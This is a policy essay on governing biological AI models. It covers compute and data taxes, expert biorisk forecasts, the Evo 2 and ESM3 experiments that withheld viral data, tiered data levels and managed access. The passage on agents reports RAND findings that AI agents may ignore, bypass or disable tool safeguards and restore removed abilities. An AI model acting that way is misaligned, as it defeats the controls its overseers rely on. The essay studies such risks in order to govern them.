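Jacobsen, Knittel, Sallee and van Benthem (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, worked out how much a government loses when it taxes something related to a harm instead of the harm itself. Under certain conditions, a familiar regression statistic measures that loss.

Let hᵢ be the expected harm from model i and tᵢ the tax on it. If the tax is too low, developers release some models that do more harm than they are worth. If it is too high, they withhold models that are worth releasing. When developers respond to a charge in a straight line, the loss grows with the square of the error:

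loss = ½ × k × Σ(hᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here k is the strength of the response, and Σ means the sum over all models. If the tax can depend only on compute, the government does best by setting it with a linear regression of harm on compute. The squared errors that remain determine the loss.

R² is the share of the variation in harm that the regression explains, from 0 to 1:

R² = 1 − Σ(hᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

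In the denominator, h̄ is the average harm, which is also the best flat charge per model. R² is the proxy tax's improvement over that flat charge as a share of the ideal tax's improvement. If R² is 0.3, the proxy tax achieves 30% of the possible gain.

The result holds only if developers of dangerous models respond to a charge about as strongly as developers of harmless ones, and switch from one kind of model to another about as readily. The tax also mustn't change how harmful a given model is. Finally, developers' responses must be linear in the size of the charge, which fails once the charge is so high that they give up altogether.

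In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 models each cause $100 million of expected harm and the others cause none. Ten of the 1,000 are frontier models, including one of the 20 harmful ones, and the other 990 use so little compute that it rounds to zero. The government could tax compute, or it could define a dangerous field and charge for every model in it.

| Tax base | R² |
|---|---|
| Compute | 0.003 |
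| Broad label: 100 models, including all 20 dangerous ones | 0.18 |
| Narrow label: 25 models, including 15 dangerous ones | 0.44 |
| Narrow label: 25 models, including all 20 dangerous ones | 0.80 |

Taxing compute achieves almost nothing. Taxing models by the broad label also looks poor. It covers every dangerous model and exempts 90% of the field, but four out of five developers who pay have done nothing dangerous. The tax is $20 million per labelled model, the average harm within the label, which is much too low for the dangerous models.

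In this example, though, the straight-line condition would probably fail. Suppose each model is worth $5 million to its developer. A $20 million charge then drives out all 100 labelled models, preventing $2 billion of expected harm but losing $500 million of value, for a net gain of $1.5 billion. The ideal policy would stop only the 20 dangerous models, for a net gain of $1.9 billion. The broad label therefore achieves 79% of the ideal gain, far more than one would expect from its R².

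That is a point in favour of a domain-differentiated tax, but the tax now works as a ban on the whole category. A licensing authority that used the same label could examine the 100 models and allow the 80 harmless ones, worth $400 million. Reviewing all 100 at $50,000 each would cost $5 million. The authority would need reviewers who could tell harmless models from dangerous ones, which is difficult at present because basic measurements are lacking.

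### Compute, data volume and labels

Nobody can yet run this regression on real biological models, because estimates of their harm rest on opinion, compute figures exist for only a minority of them, and RAND hasn't published its scores for individual tools. The evidence still suggests how well each tax base would track the danger.

The R² for compute across all AI models depends heavily on whether frontier models are dangerous. If most of the expected harm comes from the largest general-purpose models, a compute tax could work reasonably well overall, as its supporters argue. Among biological models alone, the R² would probably be low, because the harmful abilities that worried RAND's assessors, such as predicting immune evasion, depend more on suitable data than on model size.

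In 2023, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax that multiplies a model's parameters by the bytes of its training data and by a factor that depends on the type of data. They illustrated it with a $1 billion tax on ChatGPT, assuming 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. That implies a factor of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte.

A tax on parameters times data is close to a compute tax, because a common rule of thumb puts a language model's training compute at six operations per parameter per token of data. For Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, the rule gives nearly the same figure as in the table of tax bills. At the ChatGPT factor, the tax would be about $47 million for Evo 2 and $13 for a small virus model with 100 million parameters and one gigabyte of sequences.

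The factor for data type could close the gap. To charge the small virus model $1 million, the government would have to multiply its factor by about 80,000. If the higher factor covered all genetic sequences, Evo 2's bill would be about $3.7 trillion, so the increase would have to apply only to pathogen sequences. Sammet and Wale, who wanted to spare narrow models, listed genomics among the fields that a crude data tax would unfairly burden.

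Data volume is also a poor guide to which data a developer used. Viral proteins make up about 2% of UniProtKB, a large protein database that Epoch AI examined, and only some of those come from pathogens. A developer who removed every viral sequence would cut a tax on data volume by about 2%. The Arc Institute left certain viral sequences out of Evo 2's training data, a precaution that such a tax would hardly reward.

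A label for the model's field looks better in principle because it can reflect the kind of data the model was trained on, but its boundaries are hard to set. A narrow label such as "pathogen prediction" is easy to justify, and training on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, could be a sign that a model belongs under it. Only 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data in Epoch AI's database used GISAID. But protein engineering had the most tools marked for immediate attention in the RAND index, according to Manlangit and colleagues, and it is one of the largest categories in the field and the source of many potential medicines.

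So one label misses many of the tools of concern, and the other covers much of ordinary biomedical research. A finer label could name specific abilities, such as predicting immune evasion in human viruses, but officials would then have to examine each model, as a licensing authority would. Zakaria adds that the boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are blurring, so fixed categories miss risks that arise where these types of AI meet.

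### Agents that use the tools

Running a biological tool often takes expertise, because the user has to pick the right one, prepare its input, write scripts and interpret the output. AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan and use software on their own, can now do some of this work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have dangerous abilities that don't show up when evaluators test either alone. The forum, an industry body whose members develop the largest models, cites a June 2026 RAND study in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

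The concern is that agents will let less skilled people use tools that are already public, and help experts link several tools into a more capable process. Most of this is a forecast, and the forum calls its list of risks preliminary. Being able to operate a tool also falls far short of being able to make a pathogen. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center attribute the risk more broadly to the combination of frontier models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing.

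Any tax on training is awkward to apply when the harm comes from combining models. Suppose a toxin-design tool causes $1 million of expected harm when only experts can run it and $10 million once an agent can run it for anyone. Neither developer alone causes the extra $9 million. The agent's developer pays the same compute tax whether or not the agent can reach the tool, and the tool's developer may have paid a few dollars years earlier. The person who connects them may do no training. Epoch AI noted in the instructions for compiling its database that training compute usually doesn't apply to agents that coordinate existing models.

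Supporters of a compute tax can reply that agents make it more relevant to biology. If the danger requires a capable general-purpose agent, it requires an expensive training run, and a tax on that run falls on one necessary part of the combination. This is a fair point, though it weakens as smaller open models become able to do the same job. The tax would also be the same whether or not an agent's operator blocks access to hazardous tools, so it gives operators no reason to do so.

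Controls at the point of use don't have that problem. For higher-risk work, the Frontier Model Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, logs and human review. Chan and colleagues also want safeguards on the whole system when an agent connects to biological databases, code or laboratory equipment. Safeguards inside the tool probably aren't enough, because recent RAND experiments suggest agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

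AI agents may also make the counts less useful. The Frontier Model Forum expects that non-experts could use agents to build or adapt narrow tools, and that agents could help restore abilities a developer had removed from a model. Epoch AI finds biological models by searching for the papers that introduce them, and someone who builds a tool with an agent for private use has no reason to write a paper.

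## Expert estimates of the risk: can a tax rate be set?

A label such as "pathogen prediction" can identify who owes a special tax, but the government still has to choose the amount. For a corrective tax, it needs an estimate of each model's expected harm. No engineered pandemic has happened, so officials can't base that estimate on past cases. The nearest evidence is what experts have told researchers about how likely such an epidemic is and how much AI would change the odds.

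### What forecasters think

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. The institute asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

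Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and a partner organisation, SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. A later survey suggests that the experts' estimate has nevertheless not risen to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists nearly the same question, except that an outbreak causing $1 trillion of damage also counted. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

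Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, came closer to estimating the expected harm in money. His model of epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group multiplies the number of people with relevant training by their chances of making a virus, trying to use it and succeeding, and by the likely deaths. He estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and could also help plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or $100 billion at the value the US government puts on a life, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

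Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median chance was 0.6%, but they had seen Righetti's estimates first, which may have pulled theirs closer. Their uncertainty grew at each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for the number of deaths.

In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps to discover new epidemic viruses, which is nearer to what specialised biological models might do. Expected deaths then rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. This estimate still covers any technology with that ability, not a single model. Respondents to a related question, about whether a workable design for an epidemic virus already exists, split into two camps, and the median of such a split can be a number that almost nobody believes.

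Other ways of asking experts produce much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which participants saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. By comparison, a yearly chance of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years. But Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or $100 billion of financial loss as a catastrophe. At Righetti's value for a life, a million deaths is a loss nearly ninety times as large as $100 billion, so a single probability covering both can't be turned into expected harm. Saeri and colleagues also describe their figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

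### What the laboratory trial measured

Forecasters have to guess how much AI helps people in a laboratory, and experiments can check part of that guess. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading chatbots without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

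The trial had so few successes that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, it would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that chatbots raise the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but a modest effect remains likely.

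A corrective tax should cover marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could do without it. Comparing chatbots with the internet alone is the right kind of test, but the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to join the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not suit a worst-case estimate, and later models may help more. The trial also has little bearing on a protein-design tool, which would mainly help people who already have laboratory skills. A comparable experiment would give trained biologists a design problem with and without the tool. RAND notes that even assessments of how AI agents work with such tools are limited.

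The trial changed the forecasters' views only a little. Parry and colleagues report that the median respondent had expected 27% of the chatbot group to succeed. After learning the true figure, 26 people lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which chatbots made novices five times as successful, respondents gave a median of 0.7%. Even that result would only roughly double the original 0.3%, because an attacker also needs the motive, the materials and luck. The forecasts converged after the trial, but respondents had also seen each other's answers, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

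Sceptics think most of this evidence is too weak to support a number. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) examined research on chatbots and biological tools and called it nascent and often speculative. Earlier tests of chatbots fit that view. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants that found at most a mild benefit, and a RAND exercise in which chatbots made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. They also cite an analysis arguing that such tests understate the danger, because hands-on knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume. They advise against comparing the studies directly, since some test written answers and others test laboratory work. Weak evidence of harm is a reason to distrust a high tax rate, but it doesn't show that the rate should be low.

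### From a yearly total to one model

The main forecasts concern general-purpose language models and the yearly chance of an epidemic from all sources, but setting a tax on a narrow model requires an estimate of the risk that model adds. Suppose an epidemic would do $10 trillion of harm. If publishing the model adds a one-in-ten-million chance of one, the corrective tax is $1 million. If it adds a one-in-100,000 chance, the tax is $100 million. A laboratory with $5 million in assets could pay the first tax but not the second. Both are far more than the compute tax on a typical small model, which would be less than $100.

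Officials can't tell from the surveys which figure is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the estimated chance of an epidemic rose by 1.2 percentage points, which is an expected loss of $120 billion a year if the harm is $10 trillion. Suppose for illustration that narrow biological models account for 1% of that increase, or $1.2 billion. Divided equally among the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, this is about $1 million each. If it all comes from 13 models, the number in the top group of RAND's index, it is about $92 million each. The tax could therefore be affordable or prohibitive, depending on how officials divide the same total. These figures are also yearly, so a single charge at publication would have to cover later years too.

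Officials can set a corrective tax despite uncertainty, because Kaplow and Shavell's theorem sets it at the average of the possible harms. But they then have to decide how much weight to give the worried experts. If they give the $100 million estimate a weight of 1% and the $1 million estimate a weight of 99%, the tax is about $2 million. If they give the higher estimate a weight of 10%, the tax is $10.9 million. A laboratory whose model is worth $5 million to it would publish only if the weight were below about 4%. No survey or experiment can currently show whether the right weight is 3% or 5%.

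A tax on expected harm should be based on the mean estimate, but surveys usually report medians. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, 90% of which gave between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for products of several quantities, the mean is about four times the median, and a tax based on the median would be about a quarter of the expected harm.

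The right rate also depends on what precautions others take. The institute's median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their safeguards and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk above the 0.3% baseline. If a model's danger depended on the same weaknesses, the corrective tax on it would fall by a similar proportion, even though the model had not changed.

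Better methods might eventually narrow the range. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways parts can fail and combining the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think this approach works poorly for advanced AI because nobody can list its possible failures in advance, and they find no consensus on the best method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats calculating a model's risk directly from its abilities as infeasible and relies on expert judgement to connect the two, so a tax rate based on its method would still rest on opinion.

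Faivre and Cen, who regard the probability of an AI catastrophe as speculative, suggest that a government unsure of the cost of the harm can set a tax below it and still collect revenue. This is reasonable when each unit of activity does a little harm. But if releasing a narrow model has an expected harm of $100 million, a $1 million tax would raise $1 million and allow the release.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

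In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman raised a more radical objection to calculating expected harm. He noted that people have too little experience of a new danger to know how widely its outcomes could vary. Allowing for that ignorance makes the tail of the probability distribution "fat", meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse.

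He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Suppose its value quadruples each time a person's consumption halves. If the tail is fat, ten halvings might be only eight times less likely than five, but an extra dollar is worth 1,024 times as much after ten as after five. Each worse outcome adds more to the average than the last, so the average loss is infinite. With a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, extreme outcomes become unlikely so quickly that the average is finite. Weitzman could get a finite answer from a fat tail only by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, and the answer then depended heavily on that limit.

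William Nordhaus, who created the DICE climate model, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite. The second condition also implies that society should give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which people don't do.

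Nordhaus's reply makes the calculation possible, but the answer is still imprecise because it depends heavily on the assumed maximum death toll. Suppose an epidemic has killed at least 10,000 people, and each hundredfold increase in the death toll is ten times less likely. If no epidemic can kill more than a million people, the average toll is about 190,000. If the limit is 100 million, the average is about two million, and if it is the whole world population, about 18 million. Righetti found a similar pattern in data on past epidemics. Most of the averages he compared were between one million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people.

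The fat tail is a problem for any policy that compares expected harm with benefits. If expected harm is unlimited, a corrective tax would be too, and a licensing authority using the same calculation would refuse every model with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe. That might include a general chatbot or an ordinary tool for analysing DNA. Both the tax and the licensing rule would need an assumed limit on the worst-case harm, and experts would disagree about what it should be.

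### Does a licensing authority need the same number?

Defenders of taxes can therefore argue that licensing only hides the estimate, since an authority that approves a model has in effect decided that its benefits exceed its expected harm. This is correct, but the authority doesn't always need a precise figure. Suppose estimates of a model's expected harm range from $1 million to $100 million. Whichever estimate is right, the authority should refuse the model if it is worth $500,000 to society and approve it if it is worth $200 million. A tax anywhere in the range gives the same two results when the developer's gain equals society's. If the model is worth $5 million, the right decision under either instrument depends on how much weight to give the worried experts, which is disputed.

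Licensing has a clearer advantage when an authority can attach conditions. Suppose a model is worth $8 million if anyone can download it and $7 million if only vetted users can reach it, and vetting cuts the expected harm by 90%. Controlled access is the best choice if the expected harm of open release is between $1.1 million and $70 million, and an authority can require it without knowing where in that range the harm falls. A tax with a 90% discount for controlled access would lead to the same choice, but the laboratory would owe between $110,000 and $7 million, depending on the estimate of harm. A university that gives its models away might be able to pay the lower bill but not the higher one, which would make it abandon a useful project.

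Different decisions need different amounts of information about the harm:

| Decision | What officials or judges need to know |
|---|---|
| Set a corrective tax | Expected harm per model, in money |
| Set punitive damages after a near miss | The same, with evidence from the near miss |
| Approve or refuse a model | Whether expected harm exceeds the benefit |
| Require controlled access | Whether the harm prevented exceeds the benefit lost |
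| Choose which models to inspect first | A ranking |
| Award ordinary damages | The harm that happened and what caused it |

Rankings are easier to produce than probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that places AI risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind each judgement. An agency that can inspect only 50 of 1,000 models could use these bands to choose which to inspect, but not to decide when to refuse one. Governments have also prohibited some things without pricing them, as in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable. That reasoning is harder to apply to a biological model, since the same model might help design a vaccine.

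Checking an estimate against a fixed threshold takes less precision than setting a tax rate, but the result can still be unclear. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Righetti compares his $100 billion estimate with that definition and concludes that the AI abilities in his scenarios would justify targeted safeguards. But his range starts at $10 billion, so the damage may or may not meet the financial part of the definition.

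Refusing a model also implies an estimate of its risk. An authority that refuses a model worth $20 million to society is assuming that the model adds more than two chances in a million of a $10 trillion disaster. Officials could publish this break-even figure with each decision, which would expose inconsistent refusals and let outside experts focus on whether the risk exceeds it. They would also need to know what the model is worth, and applicants have every reason to exaggerate. Under a tax, the developer judges that value and officials need to estimate only the harm. This helps when officials know the harm well and the benefits poorly, but for narrow biological models they know neither well.

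## Experiments with withheld data, and schemes for controlling access

Controlling access to data lets officials act before anyone trains a model, so they don't have to estimate the benefit and harm of each model separately. But they need evidence that the data affect what a model can do. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two of the largest biological models, provided some by leaving viruses out of the training data and testing the resulting models.

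### Two models trained without certain viruses

EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets users query the model on the company's computers without downloading it. It also publishes a smaller version that anyone can download, and it removed all viral sequences from that version's training data. The public model then did worse on virus-related benchmarks. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the drop as noticeable, while *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, describes it as substantial. Neither gives a figure.

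Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, including genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). They then tested the model on those viruses in several ways.

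One test measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next letter of a sequence. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the letter that actually comes next at position i, then over N letters:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Brixi and colleagues found high perplexity on the viruses they had excluded from training. A perfect model has a perplexity of 1, and a model that guesses, giving each of the four DNA letters a probability of one quarter, has a perplexity of 4.

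Another test used laboratory measurements of how well many mutated variants of a protein work. A model that has learned the rules for that kind of protein should give higher probabilities to the variants that work better. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between Evo 2's probabilities and the measurements for proteins from viruses that infect humans. For bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with the best protein models of a similar type.

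Finally, they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses and compared the output with the natural proteins. The match was essentially random. With 20 amino acids to choose from, random guessing would get about 5% of a protein's sequence right if all were equally common.

Evo 2 remained useful for other work, including medical genetics, after its developers removed one ability. For example, it set a new best score in predicting which mutations in the non-coding parts of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, stop the gene from working.

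Evo 2 used more than twenty times as much compute as the 2023 US reporting threshold for biological models, but it did no better than chance at reproducing human viral proteins. A compute tax on the model would have been almost the same if its developers had included the viruses in its training data.

### What the results leave open

Both experiments changed the data and kept compute roughly constant. They show that a large amount of compute doesn't make up for missing data, at least in these models, but not how capable a small model would be with the right data, the case that matters most for narrow high-hazard models.

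The difficulty of the task may also explain part of the low scores. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compares 41 sets of measurements on viral proteins with 33 on cellular proteins. ESM-2, a family of models that many other developers have adapted, did systematically worse on the viral ones, possibly because viral proteins are scarce in its training data. In that case, the cause would again be the data. The cleanest test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the viruses and one without.

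The benchmarks also measure only prediction on a computer. The results suggest that withholding data reduces a relevant ability, but they do not show how much it reduces the chance of a pandemic. A tax office would therefore not know how large a discount to give developers for leaving data out.

When one developer leaves data out of an open model, other people who hold the data can still train on them, and Brixi and colleagues warn that further training could undo the exclusion in their own model. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports later gains on viral proteins in a model derived from the public ESM3. Exclusion by a single developer is therefore a weaker control than the first test scores suggest, and Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data before any developer can get them.

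### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could be expected to learn from it. The levels' name recalls the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle physical pathogens, but the two sets of levels don't correspond.

| Level | Data | Who gets access | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
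| BDL-0 | All other biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed accounts | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
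| BDL-3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread or evade immunity | Users with approval for a particular use | Work inside a secure research platform |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that enhance those traits in potential pandemic viruses | Users who pass screening beforehand | The same, with stricter identity checks and records |

The main division is between BDL-1 and the levels above it, which mostly cover functional data. These data link changes in a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matter most for dangerous abilities, because living cells are too complicated for a model to work out a virus's behaviour from its sequence alone.

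Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this assumption may be wrong, since several models already use sequence data alone to predict how well viruses function. If models can learn enough from large amounts of sequence data, the levels will need revision. The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 withheld mainly the kind of data that belongs in BDL-1, which has the lightest restrictions, so they neither settle this question nor directly support the strict controls on functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses and want researchers to test them by adding and removing particular datasets.

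The rules would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall files that laboratories around the world already hold. New functional data are easier to control, since producing them takes money and expertise. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, recommends that governments reassess the restrictions regularly.

A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and directly review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would also cover private companies, whereas the main US biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering apply only to institutions that accept grants from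 the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules because vague ones have caused trouble before. They criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen, but they define their own levels with the same phrase, applied to what a model could learn. They leave the board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, types of data and amounts. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different levels.

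### Bringing the code to the data

For BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. An approved researcher sends code to a secure platform, which runs it on isolated computers that hold the data. Staff check the results before releasing them, so the researcher can study the data without having a copy. If the researcher trains an AI model on highly hazardous data, the platform also keeps the model's weights.

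OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already let approved researchers analyse patient records without exporting them. Neither was designed for large AI training runs, which would need secure access to many more chips.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes a similar platform at All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed agreements that made them responsible for their researchers' conduct. Each researcher completes training, passes an examination and publishes a description of every study. Researchers can build a machine-learning model on the platform but can't take it off the platform. The National Academies thinks this restriction may make All of Us a poor example for AI training data in general. For the most hazardous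 pathogen data, however, keeping the model there is an advantage, because the model may contain much of what makes the data dangerous.

### Managed access to the models

Some developers will train dangerous models on data that no rule covers. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose controlling access to the models themselves. They draw on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts to set four risk levels, and they distinguish between downloading a full model and using it through an API.

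| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
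| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A model accessed through an API is treated one level less strictly because the developer can watch for unusual patterns of requests, refuse some requests and update the safeguards. Anyone who downloads the full model can remove the safeguards.

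A developer assigns the level based on how someone might misuse the model. New experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and good performance across many organisms all raise the level. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, although it has less potential for misuse because of the viruses missing from its training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the later journal version of the Evo 2 paper, confirms that the developers made the model fully open, including its weights, code and training data.

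Checks on users become stricter at each level. A developer would check an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution to establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate. It might hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community, to confirm a reason for access. For a specific project, it would also ask for evidence such as a grant or a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often do more for risky sequences, including asking for signed approval from a biosafety officer.

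These checks would stop some people, but not a trained scientist with a genuine job and a hidden purpose. Monitoring through an API might catch such a person later, although Carter and Butchello note that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. They also warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in poorer countries. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not software, to make the decisions.

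The framework is voluntary, and developers choose the risk level themselves. A laboratory that wants its model to become popular has a reason to choose a low level. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would have legal authority over data, but Carter and Butchello leave most decisions about models to developers, funders and the platforms that host the models.

AI companies have begun to restrict access in this way. OpenAI has announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives trusted developers and government partners access to its life-science models. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, warn that defining trusted users narrowly would favour organisations with prestige, cloud contracts and government connections. They propose choosing users by their role in reducing risk, which would include diagnostic laboratories, public-health agencies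 and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks.

### Costs to open science

The National Academies objects to limits on data because researchers can't easily tell which training data lead a model to make a particular prediction. They therefore can't pick out in advance the few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting greater virulence but still let it predict that a vaccine's viral vector is harmless. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which would probably hinder research.

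The Evo 2 experiment supports both sides of this argument. Its developers excluded an entire category of data, and the model lost its value for people studying human viruses, including vaccine researchers, but kept its abilities in other fields. Broad exclusion is a reasonable choice for a general model that anyone can download, provided that virologists can use the missing data elsewhere under supervision. The BDL scheme depends on a secure platform for that work, so a government that restricted the data before building one would hinder research without getting the scheme's benefit.

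Academic incentives also discourage managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by someone who serves on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not treat a managed release as a comparable contribution. Managed release also costs money for years afterwards. Universities produce most biological models, so these incentives affect most of the field. Many journals and funders also require open data, and some developers whom Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers about what they could withhold.

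Bloomfield and colleagues reply that most biological data would remain unrestricted and that controlling the most sensitive data could make open models safer to publish. If attackers can't get the data they need to adapt a model, its developer has less reason to keep it closed. This is a good argument for controlling future datasets, but it depends on the restricted data being hard to replace.

### Delay in an outbreak

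*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, describes a hypothetical in which the BDL scheme was in force at the start of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work linked mutations to infection or immunity, so officials might have put it in BDL-3 or BDL-4.

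Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel would have had to decide whether to lift the limits before it had good evidence, and possibly before it had met.

The genome alone would probably have been in BDL-1, which requires managed access but not approval for each use. Delay is a greater risk for the functional studies that followed. A government could reduce that risk by approving vaccine developers and public-health laboratories before an outbreak, so that they could start work on the secure platform immediately. It could also suspend the limits automatically for any new virus found in patients until a panel decided to restore them, so that any delay by the panel would leave the data open.

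With an automatic exemption, officials would permanently lose control of the data, because data that become public during an outbreak stay public afterwards. The faster response is probably worth that loss when the virus is already spreading, since vaccines and tests are valuable at once and other people can study the same virus anyway. The loss is harder to justify for data on artificial changes that make the virus more dangerous.

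A fee is faster than an approval system because a laboratory can pay it and start work the same day.

### Data that are already public, and other countries

Much of the data that the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 withheld was already in public databases. The scheme would limit only new data, so it couldn't stop models from gaining abilities from existing sequences. Its value depends on how much more dangerous models could become with functional data that nobody has yet produced. Early controls could prevent a great deal of harm if Bloomfield and colleagues are right that the lack of such data is the main obstacle, but if sequence data are enough, the controls would inconvenience virologists and offer very little protection.

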